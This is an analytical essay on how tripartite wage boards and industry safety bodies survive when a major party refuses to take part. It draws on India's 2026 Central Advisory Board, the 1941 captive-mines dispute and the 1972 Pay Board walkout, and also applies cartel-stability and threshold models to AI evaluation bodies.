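# How tripartite standards bodies survive or fail when a major party refuses to comply

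## Tripartite boards, industry safety bodies and the ways a party can refuse

A tripartite board divides its seats among employers, workers and government or public members. Governments use such boards to fix minimum wages, settle strikes and advise on labour law, on the theory that people accept a decision more readily when their own representatives helped to make it. Relying on representatives also makes the boards weak, because a union federation or an employers' association can stay away, or take part and then ignore the result. Whether the board keeps its authority after that depends partly on its own rules and partly on whether some outside power, usually the state, can and will act against the party that refused.

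### How a board is built

On 21 July 2026 the Indian government appointed a Central Advisory Board to advise it on minimum wages, and within two months several national union federations were contesting the board's standing. The board's legal basis is section 42 of the 2019 Code on Wages, reproduced in Tilak Marg's *Code on Wages, 2019*. Under that section, the central government nominates every member: equal numbers to represent employers and employees, "independent persons" up to one-third of the total, and five representatives of state governments. It then picks the chair from among the independent persons.

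The Minimum Wages Act of 1948 already required equal numbers for the two sides and limited independents to one-third of the members (LawX, *Section 8 of The Minimum Wages Act, 1948*). Equal numbers stop either side from outvoting the other and let leaders on both sides tell their members that their side had as much say as the other.

The one-third limit on independents means they can never outnumber either side. On a board with *n* employers, *n* workers and *m* independents, the limit requires *m* ≤ (2*n* + *m*)/3, which reduces to *m* ≤ *n*. The independents therefore cannot rule alone, but they can decide which side wins when employers and workers disagree.

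Public members, who represent neither employers nor workers, usually hold the deciding votes on a tripartite board. They chair meetings and look for a compromise, and when they find none, their votes settle the matter. The US National War Labor Board of 1942–45 had four members from each group, so a majority was seven and either side needed three public votes to defeat the other. The losing side must then carry out a decision it voted against, while the public members who decided the vote neither pay nor earn the wages at stake. A party that keeps losing this way has an obvious motive to refuse.

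India's Code of 2019 kept parity but added the five state-government seats, which loosen the limit on independents to *m* ≤ *n* + 2.5. The notification in The Gazette of India (2026) names 17 members: four for employers, four for employees, five from state labour departments and four independents. The independents are the labour minister, who chairs the board, the top civil servants of the labour ministry and the small-business ministry, and a joint secretary from the labour ministry's wage division. All four are from the central government, although a labour ministry official had said that "two to three external members" would join, according to The Tribune's *Govt sets up panel to draft national floor wage*.

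A minister and eight civil servants therefore hold nine of the 17 seats, enough to outvote the employers and workers combined. They may not always vote together, since five of them answer to state governments with their own wage policies. Under the 1948 design, however, no proposal could pass without votes from the employers or the workers.

### The dispute over India's board

The four employee seats went to the Bharatiya Mazdoor Sangh, the Hind Mazdoor Sabha, the Self-Employed Women's Association and the United Trade Union Congress. Three other federations objected: the All India Trade Union Congress (AITUC), the Centre of Indian Trade Unions (CITU) and the National Front of Indian Trade Unions (NFITU). Auhona Mukherjee (2026), in *Trade unions question composition of minimum wage advisory board*, reported that AITUC wrote to the labour minister on 10 September asking him to withdraw the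 notification and change the board's membership so that all the major federations had seats. AITUC's general secretary, Amarjeet Kaur, called the composition "non-inclusive". NFITU's president warned that one-sided decisions would force the unions to keep striking.

Mukherjee also cited rules of 2021 that gave each side 12 seats. The Ministry of Labour and Employment's *The Code on Wages (Central) Rules, 2026* (2026) superseded them on 8 May and set no number. Rule 29, as printed in The Gazette of India's *Draft Wages Rules 2026*, leaves the nominations to the central government. The ministry could have seated all seven federations if it had 12 employee seats to fill, but with four it had to leave some out.

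AITUC argues that worker members should reflect the "organisational reach and actual presence" of the union movement, and that the government cannot satisfy the statute merely by naming four people. Article 5 of Convention No. 150 of the International Labour Organization (ILO) sets a similar standard. It commits ratifying states to consult "the most representative organizations of employers and workers", as quoted in a module from ITCILO, the ILO's training centre. Section 42 contains no such test, so the government's position seems strong on the wording of the statute.

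A national floor wage is at stake. According to Business Standard's *Centre starts national floor wage exercise, readies advisory board*, states will not be able to set their minimum wages below the floor once the government notifies it, and those with lower rates may have to raise them. The earlier national figure, which the newspaper puts at ₹176 a day since 2017, was not legally binding.

But the government, not the board, will set the floor. According to PRS Legislative Research's summary of the Code, the government "may" obtain the board's advice first, and the official who spoke to The Tribune said the government was free to arrive at its own figure. The excluded unions are fighting for seats on a body whose advice the minister can decline. The fight makes sense if the government mainly uses the board to show that it consulted employers and unions, because a letter from AITUC denying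 that the unions were properly represented undermines that claim.

By December the dispute had become part of a larger one, with protests in the street. Chanchal Mukherjee (2026), in *CITU Call Off Three-day Agitation After Govt Assures Talks On Pending Demands*, reported that CITU ended a three-day protest on its second day, after a march on Parliament that CITU said drew more than 100,000 people. The labour minister had promised to meet the unions before the next budget session and to review the four new labour codes six months after they took effect. CITU's president said there was no written agreement, and the assurances he described did not include new seats on the board.

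### Where a board's authority comes from

Some boards have authority only because the parties have agreed to accept their decisions. This consent is quick to arrange and needs no legislation, but any party can withdraw it. The Indian Labour Conference, a national tripartite forum, is an example of how weakly such consent may bind a party. CITU's national secretary, Tapan Sen, told Auhona Mukherjee that the conference had unanimously accepted a minimum wage formula and that the government then left it out of the labour codes.

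Other boards rest on a statute or an executive order. The law can keep such a board in existence when a party withdraws its consent, and it may penalize disobedience. These boards' legal powers vary widely. India's board has a secure place in the Code, but its members can only advise, and the government may issue directions to the states based on that advice.

Private contract is a third basis. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. They gave companies and unions equal seats on its steering committee, with a neutral chair from the ILO, and agreed to arbitrate disputes. Although no statute had created the committee, signatories that broke their promises faced legal claims, but the Accord did not bind companies that had never signed.

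Many boards combine these sources, and the effect of a refusal then depends on which one the party rejects. If a party withdraws its consent, the statute remains in force, but the government may have to enforce it against people who had previously complied voluntarily.

### Five forms of refusal

A party can first refuse before the board exists, by declining to nominate. On 27 October 2026 Bangladesh's labour minister said that he would publish the notice creating a minimum wage board as soon as the workers' nominees arrived. The employers had already sent their list, according to *Minimum wage board to be gazetted after workers’ list arrives, minister says* (2026). The board has four members (a chair, an independent, an employer and a worker), so one missing list held up the whole board. Nobody had refused to nominate. A union body had sent three names and then resubmitted its list after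 what its president called a technical issue. But a union that wanted to block the board could have done so by withholding its list. India's excluded federations cannot do this, because the government there does not have to wait for anyone's list.

In a walkout, a party withdraws from seats it already holds, as most of the labour members of the US Pay Board of 1971–73 did. Its effect depends on the rules about attendance. In India, a member who misses three meetings in a row without telling the chair loses the seat, and all members serve at the government's pleasure, so the government could fill a boycotting side's seats with people it chooses.

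Until it did so, the boycott might stop the board from working. Under rule 33 in The Gazette of India, the board cannot do business unless one-third of its members attend, including at least one from each side. If all four employee members stayed away, the board could not begin even if the other 13 attended. The rule lets an adjourned meeting proceed whatever the number present, but it provides for that adjournment only when fewer than one-third of members attend, not when enough attend but one side is missing.

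A party can also keep its seats and defy a ruling, meaning any award, order or recommendation that the board expects it to follow. For example, an employer may stay on the board but not pay a new wage, or a union may stay but strike against that wage. This is harder to see than a walkout because the membership list does not change.

Stalling stops just short of defiance. A party can attend every meeting, propose no figure of its own and keep asking for more time without leaving the board or disobeying it, since there is no ruling to disobey. An agreed date makes such delay easier to spot. *New wages in garment sector to take effect from December* (2026) reports that when Bangladesh's garment wage board first met, on 4 November, both sides agreed that new pay would run from 1 December. Workers also acted directly, rather than leaving the matter to their representative. *Garment workers protest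 outside Sromo Bhaban as wage board meets* (2026) reports that they protested outside the building on 23 November during a board meeting.

Going to court is slower and more formal. A party may argue that the government appointed the board unlawfully, or that the board exceeded its powers in a particular ruling. AITUC outlined such a case in its letter to a minister. A party may also challenge the backstop, the outside power that acts when a board cannot. When President Truman seized the American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the companies sued and won in the Supreme Court.

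The last way a party can refuse is to found a rival body. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies that had not signed the Bangladesh Accord set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in 2013, with its own factory inspections and no union signatories. A rival body helps the refusing party answer the charge that it rejects all standards, and it gives other dissatisfied members an alternative to join. This may harm the original board more than a vacant seat would.

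The Indian federations do not fit neatly into any of these forms. They want seats on this board but have never held them. AITUC is outside because the minister did not select it, whereas a holdout ordinarily chooses not to join. Its complaint can still weaken the board as a refusal would, if enough workers believe the four seated unions cannot speak for them.

### Four tests of survival

"Survival" can mean several things, and people who disagree about whether a board survived a refusal are often using different meanings. Four tests keep them apart:

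- The board still decides. It meets, reaches rulings and issues them.
- The other parties still follow it. Its coverage, the share of the industry, workforce or caseload that acts on its rulings, holds up outside the refuser's own ranks.
- The refuser eventually complies, whether persuasion, pressure or a court brings this about.
- The board is still tripartite. Employers, workers and government or public members all have seats, and those who fill them have some claim to speak for the people they represent.

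A board can pass one of these tests and fail another. The US Pay Board kept ruling on pay rises after the 1972 walkout, but it was no longer tripartite. A board on which one side stalls keeps all its members but decides nothing. An employer may also comply by paying the wage a board has set while its association continues to boycott the meetings.

India's board passes the test of tripartite membership on seats, since employers and employees have four each, but it is unclear whether the four worker members represent enough of the workforce. AITUC claims that the excluded unions represent substantial sections of the workforce, but the dispute has not produced the membership figures that would settle the question. The tests of obedience cannot be applied until the board makes a recommendation.

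### Industry safety bodies and shared evaluation boards

An industry safety body is an organisation funded or run by firms that sets safety standards for them and checks whether they comply. A well-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A shared evaluation board would do comparable work in artificial intelligence, testing models submitted by several developers against common standards.

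Like a tripartite board, both kinds of body depend on the people they judge. Members supply the money, the expertise and most of the information, and in an industry with only a few large firms, the body loses much of its coverage if one of them leaves. A developer can refuse in much the same ways as a party to a tripartite board. It can decline to join, leave, stay and disregard a finding, sue, or help to start a friendlier body.

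Unlike tripartite boards, most industry bodies have no worker seats, and many have no government seats either, so they lack parity between opposed interests. The member firms compete and may distrust one another, but stricter standards cost them all money, and they may all prefer milder ones. If a wage board drifts towards the employers, its union members will object. In an industry body, any such objection has to come from independent directors, insurers, customers or a regulator. The test of tripartite membership therefore needs adjusting for these bodies, and for the planned AI standards bodies, to whether the outside representation the founders built in survives a refusal.

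A party's absence also does more harm to a testing body than to a wage board. A wage board with legal powers can set a minimum wage for an employer who never attends. Evaluators can test a model that is already on public sale, but they cannot examine an unreleased one unless its developer gives them access, so a developer can prevent pre-release testing by withholding its model.

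## Judging how much damage one refusal can do

The damage from a refusal depends on how much of the body's coverage the refuser takes with it, what it gains by staying outside, and whether other parties follow. The number of members who leave is a poor guide to any of these. In November 1941 the US National Defense Mediation Board lost two of its eleven members and soon had almost no disputes left to settle.

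### How much coverage the refuser takes

Coverage is best measured by what the board exists to affect, such as the number of workers paid the set wage, disputes submitted or models tested. The share a refusing party controls may be larger or smaller than its seat on the board suggests. When a union federation leaves, its affiliated unions may stop bringing cases too, but a party's members may also keep complying during its boycott.

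Market share can also be a misleading measure of the damage. If the developer of the most capable model has a small share of the AI market, a testing body that loses that developer may be unable to test the most dangerous capabilities, even though it still covers most of the products on sale.

### What the refuser gains outside

Members of an industry safety body pay for its inspections, but a firm outside it also benefits if the public trusts the industry more. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members limit output to keep the price up while outsiders sell as much as they like at the higher price.

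D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modelled an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and set the price. They proved that an outsider always earns more than a member. This seems to imply that every member should leave, but a departure also weakens the cartel and can lower the price for everyone, including the firm that left. A member therefore has to compare its present profit with what it would earn outside a smaller cartel. With *k* members, it has no reason to leave if

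π_outside(*k* − 1) ≤ π_member(*k*).

The cartel is stable if, in addition, no outsider would gain by joining. One of their examples has *n* firms, total demand of *n*(1 − *p*) at price *p*, and a cost of *q*²/2 for a firm that produces *q*. For five firms, the profits work out as follows:

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
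| 3 | 0.137 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 0.167 | none outside |

A member of the full cartel earns 0.167 and could earn 0.177 by leaving, so it leaves. A member of a cartel of four could also raise its profit by leaving, from 0.149 to 0.151. But leaving a cartel of three would cut a member's profit from 0.137 to 0.136, so the member stays, even though the two outsiders earn more.

Large firms in a concentrated industry may have a selfish reason to stay in a safety body, because leaving would noticeably reduce the benefit they hoped to enjoy for free. In an industry of several hundred small firms, one firm's exit changes almost nothing, so firms are more tempted to leave. D'Aspremont and colleagues found that no cartel is stable when each firm is too small to affect the price.

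This reasoning applies only to a refuser that wants the body to survive without it. A firm that objects to the standard itself may be pleased if the body collapses. The firms in the model are also identical, whereas a real board may depend on one member for most of its money or expertise.

Treaties between governments raise the same difficulty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that no third party can enforce. Each country does best if the others cut pollution and it does not. No country can be forced to join, and those that sign can withdraw. An agreement can try to deter free riders by punishing them, but the remaining members must be willing to carry out the punishment.

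Barrett used two models, one of which treated the agreement as an infinitely repeated game. In both, agreements did little better than no cooperation when many countries shared the resource. A voluntary body with many small members is likely to need a backstop from the start, while one with a few large members may manage without one for longer.

### Whether others follow

When one member leaves, others may follow, but the cartel calculation assumes that they stay. A firm that pays for safety checks is at a disadvantage against a large rival that has stopped paying, and a union leader who stays on a board may look weak beside one who has walked out. Each departure increases the pressure on those who remain.

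In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave a way to calculate how far such a process will go. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the riot ends with a single rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, so an observer who judged them by the outcome would badly misread one of them.

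If *F*(*x*) is the proportion of people with thresholds at or below *x*, and *r*(*t*) is the proportion who have acted by time *t*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops when *r* no longer changes. Granovetter also described a "reverse bandwagon", in which some people stop taking part and their absence causes others to stop. A board faces this version after a refusal, and each member's threshold is the level of coverage it needs to stay.

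**An illustration.** Suppose five firms hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of a market and all belong to a safety body. The figures are invented. Each firm stays only while coverage, counting its own share, is at or above its threshold. The 25% firm refuses, which leaves coverage at 75%. The others have these thresholds:

| Firm's market share | Coverage it needs to stay |
|---|---|
| 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 70% |
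| 15% | 60% |
| 10% | 50% |

Coverage of 75% satisfies all four, so nobody follows the refuser and coverage settles there.

If the 20% firm's threshold is 80% instead of 70% and nothing else changes, that firm leaves and coverage drops to 55%. The 15% firm needs 60%, so it leaves too, taking coverage to 40%. The two remaining firms each need 50%, so they also leave. The refusal that removed a quarter of the market in the first case now destroys the body, because one other firm is slightly less committed.

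A backstop can stop the chain of exits. If a law keeps only the 15% firm in, the 20% firm still leaves, but coverage stops falling at 55%, which is enough to keep the 30% and 10% firms. Keeping in only the 20% firm would hold coverage at 75%. Keeping in only the largest remaining firm, at 30%, would do much less good, because the other three would still leave and coverage would fall to 30%. A government with limited time or legal power should therefore look for the firm whose exit would set off the others, which may not be the largest.

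The size of the first firm to refuse also matters. If only the 10% firm had refused, coverage would have settled at 90%, even with the 20% firm's threshold at 80%, as long as the 25% firm was content with that coverage.

Real parties are less mechanical than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran Granovetter's model with people who usually followed their thresholds but sometimes acted at random. A little randomness made the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups, because a random act could keep the process going past a gap in thresholds that would otherwise have stopped it. This effect was stronger in larger groups, so a board with five large members cannot count on it, and one member's unexpected decision could matter a great deal.

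### The National Defense Mediation Board

President Roosevelt created the National Defense Mediation Board by executive order in March 1941, when strikes were interrupting arms production. It had four members from labour, four from industry and three from the public. Two rival federations, the American Federation of Labor (AFL) and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), each held two of the labour seats. The board could take only disputes that the Secretary of Labor certified as affecting defence, and it received 118 in its ten months.

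The National Defense Mediation Board could not order anyone to do anything. William H. Davis, its vice-chairman and later its chairman, recalled in *Reminiscences on the National Defense Mediation Board* (1956) that it had only "the powers of persuasion" and could publish recommendations that nobody had to follow. When the first cases arrived, he sent telegrams asking both sides to resume production and come to Washington. The leader of the strikers at International Harvester, a maker of farm machinery, feared what the company might do once his members went back. Davis obtained a written promise that the company would leave conditions as they were, and the men returned to work.

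This became the board's usual method, often with a promise to backdate any settlement to the day work resumed. According to Davis, workers were on strike in every case the board received in March, but by October they were at work in every case on its docket. Davis had reason to view his own board favorably, but the comparison fits what the board was trying to do. Roosevelt had also talked of taking over the mines during a coal dispute that spring, and Davis thought the board's recommendations carried more weight afterwards.

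The dispute that ended the board's work concerned "captive" coal mines, which steel companies owned to supply their own mills. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strikes in 1941 and Strikes Affecting Defense Production* (1942) gives the sequence of events. The United Mine Workers, a CIO union led by John L. Lewis, already had a union shop in nearly all the commercial mines, which required every miner there to belong to the union. Most captive mines had the same wages and conditions but no union shop. On 15 September about 53,000 miners at captive mines went on strike to get one.

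The practical difference was small. *Strike Threat*, a press report from that November, said 95% of workers in these mines already belonged to the union, so the demand concerned the other 5%, perhaps 2,700 people. But a union shop would also have protected the union against losing members later, and the steel companies were resisting the principle of a union shop.

The miners went back to work after five days, under a 30-day truce. When the truce produced no settlement, the board proposed that either it or a special panel arbitrate. Davis recalled that the companies accepted a special panel. Lewis rejected both options, and the miners struck again on 27 October. Three days later the union agreed to reopen the mines until 15 November while the full board considered the case, but neither side promised to accept the result.

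On 10 November the board voted 9–2 against the union shop. The two dissenters were Philip Murray, president of the CIO, and Thomas Kennedy, secretary-treasurer of the United Mine Workers, the union that had demanded it. TIME reported that both AFL members voted with the employers and the public members. Industry and the public held seven of the eleven seats and could have won without the AFL, but its votes made it harder to say that everyone else had defeated labour.

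Murray and Kennedy resigned at once. According to *Strike Threat*, they wrote to Roosevelt that the decision had made it impossible for labour to keep its confidence in the board. The AFL's two members had shown no loss of confidence, and they stayed. That left the board with nine members, who still represented employers, workers and the public.

But the CIO also withdrew its disputes, and the board had little else to do. TIME's *New Mediation Board* describes stenographers polishing their fingernails and board members going fishing. An unsigned article from the period, reposted as *1941 labor arbitration* (2013), also reports that all CIO unions refused to submit cases and that CIO advisers and officials boycotted other defence agencies.

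TIME explained the lack of work by calling the CIO and labour disputes "practically synonymous", which was an exaggeration, since the AFL also had strikes. Of the major strikes of 1941 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics described individually, seven went to the board. CIO unions were involved in six of them, and the seventh was a strike by AFL electricians in New York. Seven large cases out of 118 are too few to establish the CIO's exact share of the board's work, but they suggest why the loss of two seats out of eleven could take away most of that work.

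The contagion also differed from that in the five-firm illustration. The CIO's unions left as a group when their federation's president had just resigned from the board, rather than each waiting to see how far coverage had fallen. Granovetter allowed for such ties by giving friends more weight than strangers. In his example, a man will join a riot once half the crowd has joined. He sees 48 rioters among 100 people, which is too few. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends are rioting and each friend counts double, he perceives 63 rioters among 120 people, or 52.5%, and joins. Murray's departure presumably counted for much more to a CIO union than the continued presence of two AFL men.

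### Whether the refusal paid

The captive miners struck for a third time on 17 November. This time miners in the commercial pits walked out in sympathy, although most of them already had a union shop. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 100,000 of these sympathy strikers and recorded considerable violence. The steel mills were short of coal while the government was pressing them for more output.

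On 22 November the union accepted Roosevelt's proposal that the miners go back to work and a special board of three make a final decision. The members were Lewis, US Steel president Benjamin Fairless, and John Steelman, the director of the government's Conciliation Service. On 7 December the board awarded the miners the union shop. Coal Age (2012) records that Steelman, who chaired the panel while on leave from his post, voted for the award and that Fairless dissented.

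The union therefore won what the Mediation Board had refused it four weeks earlier. It had needed six of the old board's eleven votes and got two, whereas on the new board it needed two of three, and Lewis, its president, cast one of them. Its later strikes and the CIO's withdrawal had not won it the right to arbitration as such, because it had rejected a special panel in October, when the companies were willing to accept one. They were followed, however, by an arbitration in which the union had to persuade only one outsider.

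This does not show that the resignations alone won the victory. The strikes threatened the steel supply, which probably worried Roosevelt more than an idle board did. The union also took a risk by promising to obey a decision that might have gone against it. Preis (1941), writing in a Trotskyist newspaper before the award, treated the acceptance of binding arbitration as a retreat, forced on the miners by 50,000 troops ready to break the strike and by weak support from other CIO leaders. He was a partisan who wanted the strike to continue, but his article shows that the outcome did not look certain at the time.

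The timing helped the union as well. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on the day of the award, and unions across the country called off strikes and promised to keep war production going. If the dispute had lasted a few more weeks, Lewis would have found it much harder to threaten another stoppage.

The refusal was fatal to the board. It no longer had cases to decide, and the union it had ruled against got what it wanted elsewhere. Any other party that lost a vote could see that leaving might bring a better result than complying. Roosevelt replaced the board in January 1942 with the National War Labor Board, which had wider powers.

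### What the threshold model leaves out

Before a refusal, nobody knows the other parties' thresholds, and a member may not know its own until it has to choose. Granovetter acknowledged that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. An analyst can infer them afterwards from the order in which people joined, but thresholds inferred this way explain little about the outcome because they were derived from it.

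Granovetter suggested learning from earlier groups to predict later ones, and described an attempt by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's circumstances affected her threshold, then tried to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold method did worse than ordinary statistical methods when those circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more than half. Granovetter warned that even then, some of the information could not have been collected in advance.

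Tripartite boards offer much less evidence, because there are few of them, they differ widely, and each may face only one serious walkout. A board can use the arithmetic to test several plausible thresholds and see which party's departure would lead the others to leave. If coverage holds at every threshold, the board can probably wait. If coverage collapses when one member becomes slightly less willing, the board needs to talk to that member before dealing with the refuser.

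That conversation introduces bargaining, which the model leaves out. In the illustration, the 20% firm leaves because coverage is 75% and it wants 80%. Its departure would bring down the whole body, so the others might offer it lower fees or a longer deadline to stay. A firm that knows this can claim a higher threshold than it really has. Even a public statement is uncertain evidence of a threshold. An AI developer that makes a safety pledge conditional on its rivals' conduct has announced something like one, but it can revise the pledge when the condition is tested.

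Thresholds also depend on what is offered. In October 1941 Lewis would not accept arbitration by anyone, but by late November he had accepted it from a panel of three on which he held a seat. Anyone calculating from his October position would have assumed that he would refuse every offer.

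## Carrying on when a party leaves its seats empty

Roosevelt replaced the National Defense Mediation Board about two months after the CIO's members resigned. Instead of replacing a board, a government can let the remaining members carry on, appoint substitutes, turn the board into a public body or give the decision to another authority. The board's founding rules often determine which of these options are lawful, and the people who wrote them may not have expected anyone to leave.

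### What each choice costs

The quickest course is to continue with the members who still attend, if the quorum rule allows it. Some rules require only a minimum number of members, so a board can set wages with no worker representatives present. Others, like India's, require each side to attend, which gives each a veto. A compromise would be to require both sides at the first meeting but not at a second one called with fair notice, so the absent party would lose its veto but would still have had a chance to speak.

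A board that decides cases without a quorum may have to decide them again. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on American labour disputes, is not tripartite, but it needs three of its five members to decide a case. For more than two years it had only two members, who decided almost 600 cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court held, in *New Process Steel v. NLRB*, that two members had no power to decide cases. The board lacked a quorum again in 2025. Management Memo's *President Trump Announces Nominees for Two Vacant Seats* (2025) explained that confirming both nominees would give it a quorum and probably allow it to start issuing decisions.

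Empty seats also change the voting. On a board with five members each for workers, employers and the public, eight votes make a majority, so the employers need three public members to join them. If the five workers leave, six of the remaining ten votes make a majority, and the employers need only one public member. The workers' absence makes it easier for employers to win votes, which in turn makes the board's next ruling easier for workers to reject.

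Substitutes restore the balance of votes. They can also restore some of the board's standing if they lead organisations whose members the ruling will affect. If the government picks people only because they are willing to sit, they cannot persuade anyone to accept the result, and the federations that stayed away will say, with some justification, that the government chose its own opponents.

A public body avoids this problem because its members do not claim to speak for either side, and it can usually decide faster. But the people who must obey its decisions had no part in making them, so it needs legal powers or broad public support. Handing the decision to a court, tribunal or minister has the same drawback, although the parties may accept this more readily if the rules provided for it before the dispute began.

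Closing the board makes sense when it has nothing left to do, as with the Mediation Board, which TIME was calling "now-defunct" by January 1942. But closure may also give the party that left what it wanted, and governments sometimes prefer to bargain for its return. Truman's government did so in 1951, when a union boycott of the Wage Stabilization Board had "hamstrung" his anti-inflation programme, according to TIME's *Mobilization*.

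### The Pay Board's first four months

In August 1971 President Nixon froze American wages and prices for 90 days. Unemployment had been rising for two and a half years without doing much to slow inflation. When the freeze ended in November, a Pay Board took over wage controls and a separate Price Commission took over price controls, both under a Cost of Living Council.

The Pay Board had 15 members, five each from labour, business and the public. IBEW Local 1245's *Phase II Facts Outlined Below* (1971) listed them for electrical workers in northern California. The labour members were all union presidents: George Meany of the AFL-CIO, I. W. Abel of the Steelworkers, Floyd Smith of the Machinists, Leonard Woodcock of the Auto Workers and Frank Fitzsimmons of the Teamsters. Meany had done similar work on the War Labor Board thirty years earlier, before the two rival federations merged to form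 the AFL-CIO. The business members included executives from General Electric, Southern Pacific and Continental Oil. A federal judge, George Boldt, chaired the board as one of its public members.

Nixon had wanted the unions on the Pay Board. When the AFL-CIO agreed to join, after a dispute over the role of the Cost of Living Council, he cited other countries' experience with wage restraint and told reporters that "without the support and cooperation of organized labor, such programs inevitably break down" (Nixon 1971, *Remarks About the AFL-CIO Decision To Participate on the Pay Board*).

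The board's main rule limited pay rises under new contracts to 5.5% a year. Bosworth (1972), in *Phase II*, explained that the government wanted inflation of 2.5% and that output per hour was growing by about 3% a year over the long run, so wage rises of 5.5% would raise the labour cost of each product by roughly 2.5%. Members from all three groups accepted this principle but disagreed on the package. TIME's *The Economy* reported that the ten business and public members outvoted the five from labour, although the 5.5% figure lay halfway between the two sides' original proposals.

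The limit had large exceptions. Workers whose pay had fallen behind under old contracts could receive up to 7%, and for a time nearly half of all wage earners were eligible. The board could also approve more where a settlement followed one that another union in a related industry had already won.

The Harvard Crimson's *Laborers Balk at Guidelines; General Strike Is Threatened* (1971) reported that two days after the board adopted the limit, several construction union leaders were urging Meany to quit the board. The Meat Cutters, with 500,000 members, proposed that the AFL-CIO consider a general strike.

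Meany stayed, and the unions won from Congress some of what the board had refused them. Their worst quarrel was over pay rises that employers had promised before the freeze and then withheld during it. Labour insisted that employers pay the arrears, and the public and business members refused. About $1 billion was at stake, which Bosworth considered minor for an economy of that size. Congress ordered employers to pay. It also exempted several fringe benefits, such as pensions and group insurance, from the 5.5% limit, which in effect raised it to 6.2%.

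The board's decisions were uneven. It approved first-year rises of at least 15% for coal miners and 14% for railway signalmen, then voted nine to five against an immediate 12% for some 150,000 aerospace workers. According to TIME's *CONTROLS*, the earlier approvals had nearly made the board a laughing stock. The magazine also reported that the labour members had begun sending alternates to most meetings. Meany's alternate, Nat Goldfinger, an AFL-CIO research director, often infuriated Boldt with his needling. Labour still had its five votes, but its leaders had mostly stopped attending, which was probably a better warning of the walkout than the angry speeches of November.

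### The dock settlement and the resignations

In March 1972 the board considered a contract that would give West Coast dockworkers, who had been on strike for months, a first-year rise of 20.6%. The labour members objected, but the board cut the rise to 14.9%, still nearly three times the general limit.

Meany, Abel and Smith resigned on 22 March. TIME quoted Meany as saying that they would not be "part of the window dressing" for a system that controlled wages for the benefit of profits. Woodcock resigned the next day. *Tuesday March 21, 1972* (1972), a summary of that day's news on a website about the 1970s, reports that Woodcock had been wavering and that Nixon's budget director, George Shultz, had visited Meany to try to keep him on the board.

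The same summary says that Fitzsimmons opposed the walkout, and he kept his seat. The AFL-CIO had expelled the Teamsters in 1957, so Meany had no authority over him. Fitzsimmons was on good terms with the White House, and his union endorsed Nixon for re-election that summer. He led one of the country's largest unions and could speak for its members, but those who had walked out would hardly have accepted him as their representative.

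The dock ruling may have triggered the walkout without being its main cause. William Gould, a law professor interviewed that week for The Harvard Crimson's *Experts React to Nixonomics As Labor Leaves Pay Board*, thought that most of the union leaders did not want "to take the rap for wage restraints". With five votes out of 15, they could expect to lose often. Meany instead blamed Phase II, the official name for the programme that followed the freeze. "We didn't fail Phase II," he said, and the Star Tribune reported his view that it had "failed America". A week after he resigned, he showed reporters tins of fruit cocktail that had cost the same in the same shop but held different weights, as evidence that food companies were evading price control.

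### Nixon's board of seven

Just before the resignations began, *U.S. Pay Board* (1972), a Reuter report in The Press, reported that members of the administration had admitted the board would be meaningless without labour. By the following afternoon, Nixon had decided to keep it. In *Remarks About the Resignation of George Meany From the Pay Board* (1972), he announced that it would continue as "a single public unit". Labour leaders could stay if they wished, and he would reduce the number of business members to balance them.

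The new board had seven members, according to The Michigan Daily's *Woodcock quits Pay Board* (1972). The five public members remained, along with Fitzsimmons and one businessman, Rocco Siciliano. The other four business members lost their seats, although they had done nothing wrong. If they had stayed, the board would have had five business members, five public members and one from labour. Business would then have needed only one public member's vote to win, and Meany's complaint that the board was run for the benefit of profits would have looked much stronger.

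The change gave the public members control. Under the old rules, they needed at least three votes from labour or business to pass anything, even when all five agreed. On the board of seven, a majority was four, so they could now pass measures without a vote from either Fitzsimmons or Siciliano.

In a short order, *Executive Order 11660*, Nixon (1972) replaced the rule on the board's composition with a statement that it would consist of whomever the President had appointed or might appoint. Members who had been serving since December did not need Senate confirmation, so the board could keep working without a break. The order also confirmed every existing rule and decision, so a union could not argue that the 5.5% limit had lapsed when the board changed.

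Nixon defended the decision by saying that only 17% of the country's 80 million wage earners belonged to the AFL-CIO. That is about 13.6 million people, and the percentage understates their importance. Bosworth described how one union's settlement became the starting point for the next, and how employers used other firms' settlements to judge what they could afford. A federation whose members negotiated many of the largest contracts could therefore affect the pay of nonmembers. Nixon also claimed that other workers were being held to 5.5%, but the coal miners and signalmen were not.

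### Whether anyone still obeyed

Unions might have responded by striking against the board's rulings. Gould warned that if employers followed the guidelines and unions struck against them, the country could be "one step short of war". Arnold Weber, one of the public members, looked back on such predictions two years later in *Labor-Management Relations in a Controlled and Rationed Economy* (1974) and could identify only two strikes against wage rulings in the entire period of controls. One was at a Connecticut printing company, which went out of business, and the other was at hospitals in New York City.

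Other strikes declined too. TIME's *LABOR* (1972) reported that stoppages in May 1972 were at a 30-year low for the month. In the first half of the year, strikes took up five seconds of each potential hour of work, or about 0.14%. Weber, who was defending a programme he had helped to run, said strikes had reached a nine-year low by 1973, but these figures did not depend on his opinion of the programme.

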